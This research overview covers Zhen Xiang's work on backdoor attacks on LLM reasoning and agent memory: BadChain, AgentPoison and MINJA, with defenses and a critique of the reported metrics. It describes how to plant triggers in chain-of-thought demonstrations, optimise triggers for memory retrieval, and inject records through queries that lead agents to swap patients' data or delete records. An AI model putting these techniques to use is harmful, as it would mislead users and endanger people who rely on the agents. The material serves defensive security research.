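# Zhen Xiang on backdoor attacks and safeguards for LLM reasoning and agents

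## Xiang's position and where it comes from

Zhen Xiang is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Georgia. He studies backdoor attacks, in which an attacker makes a machine-learning system behave normally except when its input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. His early papers dealt with image classifiers and how to detect tampering with them. Since 2024 he has worked mostly on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on agents, which use an LLM to act through software tools. Throughout this later work, he argues that an attacker can backdoor such a system by changing what the model reads, without altering the model itself.

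### Backdoors, demonstrations and memory

The standard example of a backdoor is a classifier for US street signs that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built in *BadNets*. It performed well on ordinary images but labelled a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a special sticker, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant such a backdoor by poisoning, which means slipping malicious examples into the data a system learns from. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) describe how this is done with images. The attacker takes a few pictures from one class, adds the trigger, relabels them as the class they want the model to output, and inserts them into the training set. The classifier then learns to link the trigger to that class while also learning its normal task. Its accuracy on clean pictures does not drop, so a buyer who tests it on them sees nothing wrong.

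Researchers evaluate a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered test cases in which the attack has its intended effect, and its benign accuracy, the share of correct results when no trigger is present. An attacker wants both to be high, since a model that fails at its ordinary work soon attracts attention.

Poisoning of this kind requires access to the training data, but outsiders can only send text to a commercial language model and read its reply. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gets around this obstacle through demonstrations, which are worked examples placed in the prompt to show the model how to do a task. In chain-of-thought prompting, the demonstrations also show the reasoning steps between question and answer. Anyone who can edit the demonstrations can change what the model imitates without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

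An LLM agent gives the model tools. The model plans a task and then uses the tools to carry it out, for example by querying a hospital database or clicking a button on a web page. Many agents also have a memory, a store of past tasks or knowledge. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) describe how agents usually retrieve from it. The memory holds earlier requests paired with their solutions. An encoder turns the new request and each stored one into lists of numbers, and the agent retrieves the pairs whose requests are closest to the new one. It then adds those pairs to the model's prompt as demonstrations, and the model decides what to do next. Memory therefore supplies demonstrations automatically, and a bad entry reaches the model in the same way as a good one.

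### From Penn State to Georgia

Xiang received his doctorate in electrical engineering from Pennsylvania State University in 2022, under David J. Miller and George Kesidis. He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher in Bo Li's Secure Learning Lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign before moving to the University of Georgia. His Georgia staff profile dates the postdoc from 2022 to 2024.

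Much of his work in those years was on defenses for someone who has downloaded a classifier, has no access to its training data, and wants to know whether the classifier is safe to use.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues developed a way to detect a backdoor without knowing what kind of trigger to look for. Many detectors tried to reconstruct the trigger, which required assuming how the attacker had added it, such as in a small patch or a faint pattern across the whole image. If the assumption was wrong, they could miss the backdoor. The new method used the classifier's raw scores instead. For each class, it searched from several random starting points for the input that gives that class the widest lead over the other classes. In a backdoored classifier, the attacker's target class tends to reach an abnormally wide lead whatever the trigger looks like, and an outlier test identifies it. The method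 needs no clean images, but it depends on the backdoor working reliably.

The other question was whether a detector could come with a guarantee. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, built the first "certified" backdoor detector. It takes one image from each class, adds random noise to it many times over, and counts how often the classifier puts the noisy copies into each class. It then averages these shares across the images and keeps the largest. In a clean classifier with four classes the result sits near 1/4, because each image's copies mostly stay in their own class. A backdoor with a small, sturdy trigger pulls copies of every image towards the target class, and the number rises. The detector raises an alarm if the number is high compared with the same number for a few clean models, which the defender trains on a small set of trusted images. Xiang and his co-authors proved that it will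 catch any successful attack, within the single-trigger, single-target setting they consider, for which

Δ < σ · [Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)]

Here Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any sampled image, σ is the strength of the noise, and s is the cut-off from the clean models. π is the lowest share of noisy triggered copies that are still classified as the target class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The right-hand side grows with π, so the guarantee most easily covers triggers that are hard to see and hard to disrupt, while a large, conspicuous trigger can fall outside it.

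The guarantee is more useful on some datasets than on others. Against small random-pattern triggers on a traffic-sign dataset, the detector caught 100% of attacks and the guarantee covered 98%, with no false alarms. On TinyImageNet, which has many more kinds of object, the detector caught 72% and the guarantee covered 40%, with false alarms on 10% of clean models.

Both methods examine a trained model for traces of tampering. If the attacker puts the backdoor in the prompt, the model has no such traces, so Xiang's detectors don't work against the attacks he later built.

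### The talk of October 2024 and the four claims

Xiang's fullest statement in his own name is the abstract of *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning Under Training-Time Adversaries*, a talk he gave at the University of Georgia on 17 October 2024. He begins with attackers who alter a model's training data, and warns of "potentially catastrophic consequences in safety-critical applications". After going through the two detection questions, he turns to red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and presents a backdoor attack on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM2 through their chain-of-thought prompts. This attack doesn't quite fit the talk's title, because the attacker only edits a prompt and doesn't interfere with training. Xiang closes by calling for new approaches to keep models trustworthy as practical problems change, but he doesn't name any.

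Taken together with his main papers, the position comes to four claims.

1. Demonstrations can carry a backdoor. A few altered examples in a prompt can tie a trigger to a wrong answer. Other researchers had already shown this for simple tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence.
2. Reasoning steps can carry one too, which extends the attack to harder problems. This is the subject of BadChain.
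3. An agent's memory can carry one. In AgentPoison the attacker plants a few entries that the agent is likely to retrieve only when a request contains the trigger.
4. Agents that use tools need guardrails of their own, meaning separate checks that can block an action. Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GuardAgent*, argue that filters for harmful text cannot enforce a rule such as which hospital staff may see a diagnosis.

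Xiang's talk covers the first two claims but leaves out agents. His profile at the University of Georgia's AI institute, *Zhen Xiang*, lists the creation of "guardrail agents" among his recent research topics, so he has at least publicly adopted that goal. The claim about memory rests on papers he wrote with others. He is first of six authors on BadChain and first of twelve on GuardAgent, where he shares equal credit with Linzhi Zheng, but second of five on AgentPoison, behind Zhaorun Chen. Bo Li is an author and a contact for correspondence on all three, so it would be about as fair to call this the position of Li's lab as Xiang's own.

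Xiang's lead role is clearer in the Competition for LLM and Agent Safety, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, where he is listed first of fifteen organisers. *CLAS 2024* (Xiang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes three tracks. In one, entrants tried to get harmful output from models with guardrails. In another, they received a code-writing model with hundreds of planted backdoors and had to work out the trigger for each. In the last, they had to work out the triggers for harmful actions by agents. Reconstructing triggers was the whole task in these last two tracks, whereas MM-BD and CBD both work without doing so.

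Xiang and his co-authors treat this work as part of trustworthy AI, a broad field concerned with whether people can rely on machine-learning systems. The opening of BadChain lists backdoors alongside toxic output, stereotype bias, leaks of private data and weakness against adversarial queries, which are inputs crafted to cause errors. Researchers usually use "robustness" to mean resistance to such inputs. GuardAgent similarly connects its tests of access control to privacy and its tests of rules for web agents to safety. In this framing, a backdoor is one defect among several, and engineers should be able to measure and reduce it.

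### Two position papers

Xiang co-authored two 2025 papers that argue for research agendas. Pengfei He of Michigan State University is the lead author of both. Xiang is fourth of five authors on one and ninth of eleven on the other, so the papers are weak evidence of his own views. Other researchers publish under the same name, and automatic publication lists can mix them up, but both papers list this author at Georgia's School of Computing.

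The February paper, *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025), criticizes most research on poisoning attacks for assuming that the attacker can access the data. It points out that developers filter web text heavily before training on it and supervise the people who label examples. Users tend to collect their own small sets of demonstrations, which they can check. Companies can protect the databases their systems consult with access controls and encryption. The paper concludes that the assumption is "not properly and sufficiently justified", and cites BadChain and AgentPoison, both of which Xiang co-wrote, as work that illustrates it only under "rare scenarios".

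Their second objection is that later training can dilute or reverse the effect of poisoning. A model goes through several rounds of training, and an attacker who corrupts an early round has no control over the later ones. This objection has less force against Xiang's attacks, because a poisoned demonstration or memory entry goes straight into the prompt, with no later training stage to weaken it. The objection about access still applies in full.

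Pengfei He and his co-authors want attack research to prove that an attacker can insert the poisoned data. They point to work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on the short windows in which an edit to Wikipedia could enter a snapshot that developers later train on. They also suggest that an attacker could plant records in an agent's memory just by sending it ordinary-looking requests.

The rest of the paper proposes three ways to use poisoning as a tool, but does not test them. A developer could teach a model secret trigger-and-response pairs, then query a suspected copy with the triggers to show that it was stolen. A researcher who finds that a model links engineers with men could search for small changes in the training data that strengthen the link, use them to learn where the bias came from, and then change the data to counteract it. Researchers could also corrupt single steps in worked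 examples to see which ones a model's reasoning depends on. The section on alternative views lists related lines of research, none of which contradicts the thesis.

In the June paper, *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have studied systems of cooperating agents one part at a time and should analyse them as a whole. They divide a system into its agents, each with a model, a role and tools, plus the messages between agents, the environment and the user's first request. They treat an attack as a search for the change to some component that best achieves one of four malicious goals, which are harmful behaviour, wasted resources, worse performance and leaked private data. Trust between agents is a particular worry for them, because most frameworks let an agent act on another agent's message without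 checking it. They include memory in their description of the system but leave it out of the analysis because, they say, its design varies too much. This is a sizeable gap given what Xiang had already published on memory.

A version from May 2026 adds a small experiment in which one agent plans banking tasks and a second carries them out, using GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. The attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent reads; unlike a backdoor, it needs no trigger. The attack succeeded 87% to 92% of the time when the planted text arrived with the user's task, and 96% of the time when it arrived after the second agent had finished its work. Xiang and his colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness lies in how the agents interact, but the results don't really support that. The test includes no single agent for comparison, and the attack succeeded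 only 0% to 11% of the time at the handover from planner to executor, the one point where a message passes between the two. The success rates for leaking data and for causing harm are also identical to two decimal places everywhere except at that handover, so they may not be separate measurements.

The authors are cautious about defences. They like the idea of a monitor agent that watches the others, which is close to Xiang's fourth claim, but warn that it is only as reliable as the model inside it, that it slows the system down, and that an attacker who knows about it may try to evade it. They also report a rival view that developers should begin with established security practice, such as giving each agent the fewest permissions it needs, and fix the weaknesses that turn up in real use. They present this as a complement to their own approach, though a company with a limited budget would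 probably have to choose which to do first.

### An outside attacker

In all of this work the danger comes from people who poison an example, plant an instruction in a message, or ask an agent for records they have no right to see, and from systems that comply. In his talk abstract, homepage and university profiles, Xiang does not discuss a common concern in AI safety, that a model will acquire goals its makers never intended and pursue them against their wishes. He also doesn't discuss threats to humanity as a whole, or regulation. The "catastrophic consequences" in the talk are failures in safety-critical applications. The nearest he comes to policy is a long-term goal on his homepage, to develop "theory-based defense approaches and security standards" for sensitive uses, but he doesn't say who should set or enforce the standards.

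The terms "misaligned" and "alignment" can mislead here. In the paper on data poisoning, "misaligned" behaviour means things like bias, misinformation and hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Xiang co-wrote, uses "safety alignment" for the training that keeps a model from unsafe behaviour, and tries to restore it after later training has worn it away. The paper on multi-agent systems comes closest to the other meaning. It notes in one sentence, citing other people's work, that vulnerabilities emerge when an agent's objectives diverge from the intended goals, and then returns to attackers.

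## BadChain: a backdoor in the reasoning examples

BadChain is Xiang's main evidence that a backdoor planted in a prompt can work on problems that take several steps to solve. The attacker needs to control only the prompt, and Xiang and colleagues describe two ways an attacker could do so. A user might hire a malicious outside service to improve their prompts. Or an attacker might break into a chatbot, or another tool that formats prompts, and change the prompts before they reach the model.

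### The planted step

A demonstration for chain-of-thought prompting has a question q, some reasoning steps x₁ to xₘ, and an answer a. The attacker rewrites some of the demonstrations like this:

[q, x₁, …, xₘ, a] → [q + t, x₁, …, xₘ, x\*, a\*]

Here t is the trigger, x\* is an extra reasoning step, and a\* is the wrong answer it leads to. The original steps stay in place and are still correct. The attacker usually leaves the other demonstrations clean, so the model also gets examples of how to answer when there is no trigger. The attacker then adds t to the user's question.

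In one of the paper's arithmetic examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The question is how many are left, and the poisoned solution runs:

32 + 42 = 74

74 − 35 = 39

39 × 2.1 = 81.9

The first two lines are the ordinary solution, and 39 is the right answer. The attacker added the third line, with an arbitrary factor of 2.1. After a few examples like this, the model tends to solve a new problem correctly and then multiply the result by 2.1 if the question contains the trigger.

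DecodingTrust, a 2023 assessment of GPT models, included an earlier attack that put the trigger in the question and changed the answer, but added no step to connect them. Xiang and his co-authors tried it on the same problems, and it succeeded at most 18.3% of the time. They argue that a model working through the chocolate problem arrives at 39, and that a handful of examples ending in 81.9 for no visible reason aren't enough to override that. They also asked GPT-4 what the trigger phrase meant. When the demonstrations included the extra step, it usually described the phrase as a signal to multiply by 2.1. Without the step, it replied that the phrase had no significant role. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence, but here it is consistent with the success rates.

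*Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a similar result for two small coding models backdoored through training. On inputs unlike the poisoned training examples, the attack succeeded 84.1% to 94.8% of the time when those examples included reasoning about the trigger, and at most 1% of the time when they didn't. Without that reasoning, the larger model still often produced the attacker's output on inputs similar to those examples, so the reasoning seems to matter most for extending a backdoor to new problems.

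### Results on four models of 2023

Xiang and his co-authors attacked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM2 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama2 on six benchmarks. GSM8K, MATH and ASDiv contain math problems, CSQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, StrategyQA has true-or-false questions, and Letter has tasks that involve joining the final letters of several words. The planted step moved the answer to the next option on CSQA, reversed true and false on StrategyQA, and reversed the order of the letters on Letter. The researchers tried each attack with standard chain-of-thought prompting and with self-consistency, in which the model answers ten times and the most common answer is used.

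The paper's attack success rate measures how often the model produces the planted step and follows it. A stricter measure counts only replies with the exact answer the attacker wanted, which usually requires the model to solve the original problem first. In the table, the attack success rates are the paper's own averages, and the other two columns average its results for each task.

| Model | Accuracy with no attack | Attack success rate | Attacker's exact answer |
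|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 97.0% | 83.1% |
| PaLM2 | 66.4% | 87.1% | 56.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1% | 85.1% | 64.2% |
| Llama2 | 57.9% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The gap between the last two columns is widest for Llama2 on MATH, where the model followed the planted step more than 80% of the time but gave the attacker's exact answer only 5% to 7% of the time. It had usually got the problem wrong before it reached the planted step. The user still receives a wrong answer, but the attacker can't choose which one.

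Benign accuracy mostly stayed close to normal, but GPT-3.5 fell from 59.6% to 42.6% on MATH with one kind of trigger, and Llama2 fell from 49.6% to 30.5% on GSM8K with another.

### What the attacker has to control

A BadChain attacker has to poison the demonstrations in the prompt and also get the trigger into the question. Someone who can freely rewrite the question could often do damage more simply by asking for something else. The backdoor is more useful to an attacker who poisons a set of demonstrations once and can rely on the trigger appearing in later questions.

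Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DarkMind* that the need to intercept questions and use rare words as triggers makes such attacks "a severe yet largely theoretical threat". Their attack hides instructions in a customized chatbot, which anyone can publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. Something in the model's reasoning triggers the attack, so nobody has to alter the user's question. This removes much of the need for access, although the victim still has to choose the malicious chatbot. They report success rates above 93.8% on OpenAI's o1 in several kinds of reasoning.

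BadChain's success also depends on where the trigger appears. In the main experiments, the trigger came at the end of the question in both the demonstrations and the user's prompt, and the attack succeeded over 95% of the time on GSM8K and ASDiv. Xiang and his co-authors then moved it in the prompt alone, using GPT-4 and 100 questions from each benchmark. With the trigger in the middle, the success rate was only 6% on GSM8K and 17% on ASDiv. With it at the beginning, the rates were 10% and 27%. The attack did better on MATH, at 46% in the middle and 75% at the beginning, and stayed above 90% on the three benchmarks without arithmetic. An attacker who inserts the trigger can keep it at the end, but one who waits for users to type it can't rely on them to put it there. BadChain also did poorly against agents that retrieve their own demonstrations from memory.

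A user who reads the reply may notice the attack, because the planted step is in plain sight and 81.9 chocolates is more than the sisters had before they ate any. Xiang and his co-authors respond that people often ask a model for help with problems that are too hard for them to check. Other replies go straight to another program or come back in batches too large to read. These cases are realistic, but they leave out much of ordinary chatbot use.

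### Are stronger reasoners easier to attack?

The paper claims that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy and the highest attack success rate, and Llama2 had the lowest of both. In 41 of 48 comparisons, the attack was also at least as successful with self-consistency, which usually improves accuracy, as without it.

PaLM2 and GPT-3.5 don't fit the pattern. The attack succeeded slightly more often on PaLM2, although PaLM2 was almost ten points less accurate than GPT-3.5 without an attack. This exception seriously weakens the case for a general rule, because there are only four models and they differ in size, training and developer. The stricter measure does rank the models in order of accuracy, but this is weak evidence about susceptibility, because a model that can't work out the correct answer, 39, is unlikely to reach the attacker's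 answer, 81.9.

Strong reasoning can also work against the attack. In one case where Xiang and his co-authors had asked GPT-4 to explain the trigger, the planted step led to an answer of 126%. GPT-4 calculated it, judged that it made no sense in context, and left it out.

BadChain also works on newer models trained to reason, but in one test the much weaker Llama-2-13B was about as vulnerable. Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, ran the attack on two recent open reasoning models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and on the older Llama-2-13B. With no defense, the planted step appeared in about 82%, 87% and 84% of replies respectively.

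BadChain failed, however, when Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) adapted it to multiple-choice questions about programs in *AKRASIA*. It never succeeded on Qwen3.6-35B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which both dismissed the trigger as irrelevant. The researchers did the adaptation themselves and were promoting a rival attack, so the result may partly reflect how well they adapted BadChain. One version of their own prompt-based attack succeeded 47% to 98% of the time on GPT-4, depending on the trigger, but at most 6% of the time on GPT-5.5. Other versions still averaged 44% and 60% on GPT-5.5. The researchers suspect that OpenAI has added an undisclosed defense, which would mean that susceptibility depends on more than reasoning ability.

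Neither group tested BadChain itself on a leading commercial model of 2026. On current evidence, the claim about stronger reasoners roughly describes four models from 2023 but has not held up as a general rule.

### Defenses

Because BadChain alters neither the training data nor the model, detectors that inspect them, including Xiang's own earlier ones, can't detect it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain-of-Scrutiny* that customers of a commercial model couldn't run most such detectors anyway, because they lack access to the weights and often the necessary data and computing power. Retraining on clean examples, a standard way to remove a backdoor from a model, didn't help when Truong and Le tried it on GPT-OSS-20B. The attack success rate on GSM8K rose from 86.7% to 90.1%.

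A defense therefore has to deal with the prompt, or with how the model responds to it. Xiang and his co-authors tried two that scramble the demonstrations. Shuffle changes the order of the reasoning steps, and Shuffle++ mixes up all the words in them. Shuffle was too weak, since it left attack success between 26% and 76% on GPT-4. The results for Shuffle++ were:

| Benchmark | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy with no attack, before and after |
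|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0% → 0.4% | 91.2% → 53.5% |
| MATH | 82.4% → 0.0% | 71.5% → 48.6% |
| ASDiv | 95.6% → 0.8% | 91.4% → 55.4% |
| CSQA | 99.6% → 5.3% | 86.2% → 82.4% |
| StrategyQA | 99.1% → 0.7% | 82.8% → 79.0% |
| Letter | 92.6% → 20.9% | 97.0% → 61.8% |

The paper concludes that neither defense is effective. That is fair for arithmetic, where scrambled demonstrations ruin the model's performance, but too harsh for CSQA and StrategyQA, where Shuffle++ nearly eliminated the attack and lowered accuracy by less than four points. In their conference slides, Xiang and colleagues concede that it works in "very few cases", which understates its success on two of the six benchmarks.

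However, the exception may not hold for newer models. When Truong and Le applied Shuffle++ to GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 46.3% on CSQA and from 93.9% to 31.6% on GSM8K. They didn't test StrategyQA. Their results support the original conclusion about shuffling more strongly than the original experiment did.

Chain-of-Scrutiny, another defense, needs no access to the model's weights. It prompts the model to reason through the question in detail, then checks whether the reasoning supports its first answer. In tests by Li and his co-authors, it detected about 80% of attacks on GPT-3.5 and 91% on GPT-4. But those attacks made the model choose option C whatever the question, an answer that sound reasoning would rarely support. In BadChain, the wrong answer follows from reasoning that includes the planted step, so the two contradict each other less. Truong and Le found that Chain-of-Scrutiny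 still let BadChain through 60% to 64% of the time.

Their own defense, Critical-CoT, trains the model on poisoned prompts, each paired with a reply that points out the planted step and ignores it. This training alone caused false alarms on 13.4% of clean inputs. A second stage trained the model to prefer normal replies to clean prompts, which cut false alarms to 1%. On GPT-OSS-20B, BadChain's success rate fell below 1% on all three benchmarks, and accuracy dropped by about two points at most. The defense also worked on triggers that weren't in its training examples, and models trained on arithmetic detected most planted steps in multiple-choice questions.

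This is the best result against BadChain so far, and it shows that work on the weights can help even though inspecting them finds nothing. It requires access to the weights, so a model's developer could use it but an ordinary customer couldn't. Truong and Le designed it for triggers that look out of place, and leave open whether it would catch one that depends on a topic or the user's goal. *Thought Purity* (2025) likewise trains reasoning models to resist such attacks, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

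### Longer reasoning

The models in BadChain imitated reasoning examples in the prompt. Newer reasoning models learn during training to write long chains of thought, and can do so without examples. This gives a BadChain attacker fewer examples to poison, but it has led other researchers to use training to put backdoors into the reasoning.

The results so far suggest that corrupting a model's reasoning doesn't always corrupt its answer. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) found that a backdoor planted in the reasoning often fails to carry over to the answer. Some attacks do harm without changing the answer. The backdoor in *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the answers consistent but makes the reasoning longer, by more than 17 times on one math benchmark. The victim pays for the extra computing and waits longer, and checking the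 answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

Xiang's own later work on reasoning concerns harmful requests and does not test backdoors. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, with Xiang as fifth of eight authors) tested 12 reasoning models on 310 requests that break common safety policies and 250 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. No model did well on both. DeepSeek's R1, for example, gave safe replies to 84.7% of the plain requests and 62.8% of the jailbreaks. An automated classifier graded the replies; it had agreed with human judges 88% of the time in an earlier check.

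Training a model to reason at length seemed to make it somewhat less safe. SafeChain compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version that DeepSeek had trained on long reasoning. In 350 pairs of replies, GPT-4o judged the original safer in 45.7% and the reasoning version safer in 32.3%. Making a model skip its reasoning had a much larger effect. A small version of R1 went from 36.4% safe replies on the plain requests to 99.7%, though it lost the benefit of reasoning. Forcing it to reason for longer also raised the figure slightly, to 42.2%, and larger versions of R1 were generally safer than small ones. So these results don't support a simple rule that better reasoners are easier to misuse.

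The researchers also built a training set of 40,000 safe replies that include long reasoning. Training the small model on it raised the rate of safe replies to plain requests from 36.4% to 53.4% and left the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, almost unchanged at 39.6%. Training on the same requests with replies written by GPT-3.5 raised the rate of safe replies to 95.2% but cut the coding score to 14.5%.

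## Poisoning what an agent remembers

Unlike a BadChain attacker, someone who gets a bad record into an agent's memory may never have to alter the prompt, because the agent retrieves its own demonstrations. Xiang has co-written at least four papers on agent memory. Two are about planting records and one is about stealing them. The fourth involves no attacker, but it explains why the attacks work.

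### Agents copy their own mistakes

To find records that resemble a new request q, many agents score each stored request k by cosine similarity:

sim(q, k) = E(q) · E(k) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(k)‖)

Here E is the encoder. The agent usually retrieves between one and five of the highest-scoring records.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), Xiong, Lin and colleagues, with Xiang as last author, measured how closely agents follow these records. They tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the model. One answers questions about hospital records by writing code, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on internet-connected devices. The more a new request resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern the researchers call "experience-following". This helps when the stored solution is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends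 to repeat the error. If the agent then saves its new answer, the memory holds the error twice.

They compared four rules for what to save. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent saves | Hospital records | Driving | Device attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that an LLM judges successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
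| Tasks that pass a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On two of the three agents, saving everything was clearly worse than saving nothing. The strict check did best, but it represents a human reviewer who is always right, and few companies will have one. Deleting records that had led to poor results on later tasks helped further when the strict check did the grading. With the LLM as judge, the same rule cut accuracy on device attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the judge threw out good records.

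### How AgentPoison gets its records retrieved

An attacker can exploit this habit of imitation only if the agent retrieves the planted record when a request contains the trigger. BadChain's trigger wasn't designed to cause that retrieval. When Chen and colleagues tried it on a hospital-records agent, the agent retrieved only poisoned records in 11.2% of triggered requests in one setup. With AgentPoison, the figure in the same setup was 98.9%.

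AgentPoison differs in how the attacker chooses the trigger. It searches for a trigger that makes the encodings of requests containing it far from those of ordinary requests and close to each other, whatever else the requests contain. The planted records also contain the trigger, so their encodings are in the same region. A new request with the trigger is encoded near the planted records, while a request without it is encoded near the clean ones and the agent behaves normally. On the driving agent, retrieval success fell from 80.0% to 57.4% when the researchers stopped optimizing for distance from ordinary requests, and to 63.0% when they stopped optimizing for closeness.

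The question-answering and hospital-records agents received records with harmful solutions. For the driving agent, the researchers instead took real examples in which stopping was the right decision and added the trigger to them. Each of these records is correct on its own, so checking the solutions would reveal nothing wrong, but the agent still learns to connect the trigger with stopping.

### What the success rates measure

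The attacker wanted the driving agent to stop suddenly, the question-answering agent to give a wrong or useless answer, and the hospital-records agent to delete a patient's data. Chen and colleagues tested each agent with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 and with two kinds of encoder, which makes twelve setups. They report three averages:

- In 81.2% of triggered requests, every record the agent retrieved was poisoned.
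- When that happened, the agent produced the target action 59.4% of the time.
- Across all triggered requests, 62.6% ended in the harmful outcome, such as a car leaving its safe path.

The "average attack success rate" of over 80% in the abstract matches the retrieval figure. Readers who take it as the rate of actual harm will overestimate that harm rate by almost 20 points.

Even the 62.6% is probably too high a measure of the attack's effect. Multiplying the retrieval rate by the target-action rate in each setup gives an average of about 49%, which means many of the harmful outcomes had another cause. On the question-answering agent, any wrong answer seems to count as a success, and with Llama 3 the agent got about half its questions wrong with no attack. In one of those setups, the records retrieved by BadChain's trigger were all poisoned 1.2% of the time, and the trigger never produced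 the target action, but it still scored 45.1% on the final measure.

The results for hospital records are also hard to interpret. In one Llama 3 setup, the agent produced the target action in 7.7% of cases but the harmful outcome in 68.9%, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The GPT-3.5 results make more sense: the agent adopted the plan to delete data more than 90% of the time and issued a deletion command in 54% to 58% of tests.

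Benign accuracy fell by only 0.74% on average, according to the paper, and by four points in the worst result it reports.

The abstract also says that the attacker poisoned less than 0.1% of the memory. The paper's own counts support this for two of the three agents:

| Agent | Planted records | Records in memory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 | about 23,000 | 0.09% |
| Question answering | 4 | about 10,000 | 0.04% |
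| Hospital records | 2 | about 700 | 0.29% |

The error on the third is small, because two records are very few. The hospital agent originally came with only four records, and the researchers added the rest because almost every attack succeeded against such a small memory.

Rephrasing the user's request before the agent sees it can destroy the trigger, and this defense worked better than the main text suggests. The main text calls AgentPoison resilient and reports that it still succeeded 50% of the time on driving and 62% on question answering. The result for hospital records appears only in the appendix. Success there fell to 17.0%, compared with 54% to 69% in the main tests, while accuracy on ordinary requests stayed at about 75%.

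### AgentPoison on newer models

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are old models by now. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, ran AgentPoison and six other attacks on more recent ones, using their own versions of the agents. The work is mostly independent of Xiang, though Yige Li, who shares first authorship, also worked with him on the MINJA attack described below. AgentPoison's success rates on three models from late 2025 were:

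| Model | Writing code | Question answering | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.9% | 55.6% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 43.8% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5% | 28.5% | 39.0% |

The attack still worked after the change of models, but no model was consistently the safest. On a fourth task, web shopping, it never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded 86.7% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash.

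Averaged over all tasks, attacks through memory succeeded 78.0% of the time on GPT models, compared with 60.3% for attacks through tools and 43.6% for attacks through planning. The memory figure combines AgentPoison with two similar attacks and corresponds to a poisoning ratio of 0.2, which would mean that one record in five was malicious. At a ratio of 0.1, the average was 53.1%. Chen and colleagues planted fewer than one malicious record in 300, so Feng and colleagues confirm that newer models imitate poisoned records, but not that a few such records are still enough for an attack to succeed.

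### Can an attacker write to the memory?

AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can add records to the agent's memory and that the trigger will appear in a user's request. The attacker also needs full access to an encoder, although triggers designed for one encoder often worked on others. Chen and colleagues defend the assumption that attackers can add records by pointing to agents that rely on an outside retrieval service or on sources anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. This defense is reasonable for a public knowledge base but much less convincing for a hospital's private record of its own agent's work. Pengfei He and his co-authors, including Xiang, made a similar complaint about poisoning research in general.

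MINJA, an attack Xiang helped develop, lets an ordinary user plant the records by talking to the agent. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack. Xiang is the paper's last author and one of its two corresponding authors, and Pengfei He is also an author.

The attacker picks a victim term, such as one patient's ID number, and a target term, such as another patient's. The attacker wants the agent to answer any question about the first patient with the second patient's data. A doctor could then read out the wrong prescription. The attacker doesn't have to add a trigger to the doctor's request, because the doctor types the ID number anyway.

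The attacker cannot write to the agent's memory directly, and the agent would not normally confuse the two patients. So the attacker asks about the first patient and adds a false explanation for using the second patient's data. The agent accepts the explanation, writes out its reasoning, and saves the exchange. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the explanation each time, and the agent retrieves its earlier corrupted records and imitates them. By the end, a normal question produces the corrupted reasoning, and the agent saves a record whose request looks like one a doctor would send.

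Dong and his co-authors tested this on agents running GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the corrupted reasoning, and 76.8% of the victims' later requests did so too. The second figure varied widely:

| Task | What the attacker swapped | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | Patients | 57.0% |
| Hospital records (eICU) | Medications | 90.0% |
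| Web shopping, GPT-4 | Products | 77.4% |
| Web shopping, GPT-4o | Products | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, either model | Answers | 68.9% |

Performance on unrelated requests fell by less than two points on average, except on the multiple-choice questions, where it fell by ten.

Unlike AgentPoison, MINJA doesn't need direct write access to the agent's memory, but it does need all users to share one memory. Dong and colleagues say that this design is common, and that an attacker could hijack the victim's account if each user has a separate memory. Hijacking an account is easier than breaking into the agent's servers, but an attacker who has done so can often read or change the victim's data directly, so this is a weak answer to the limitation.

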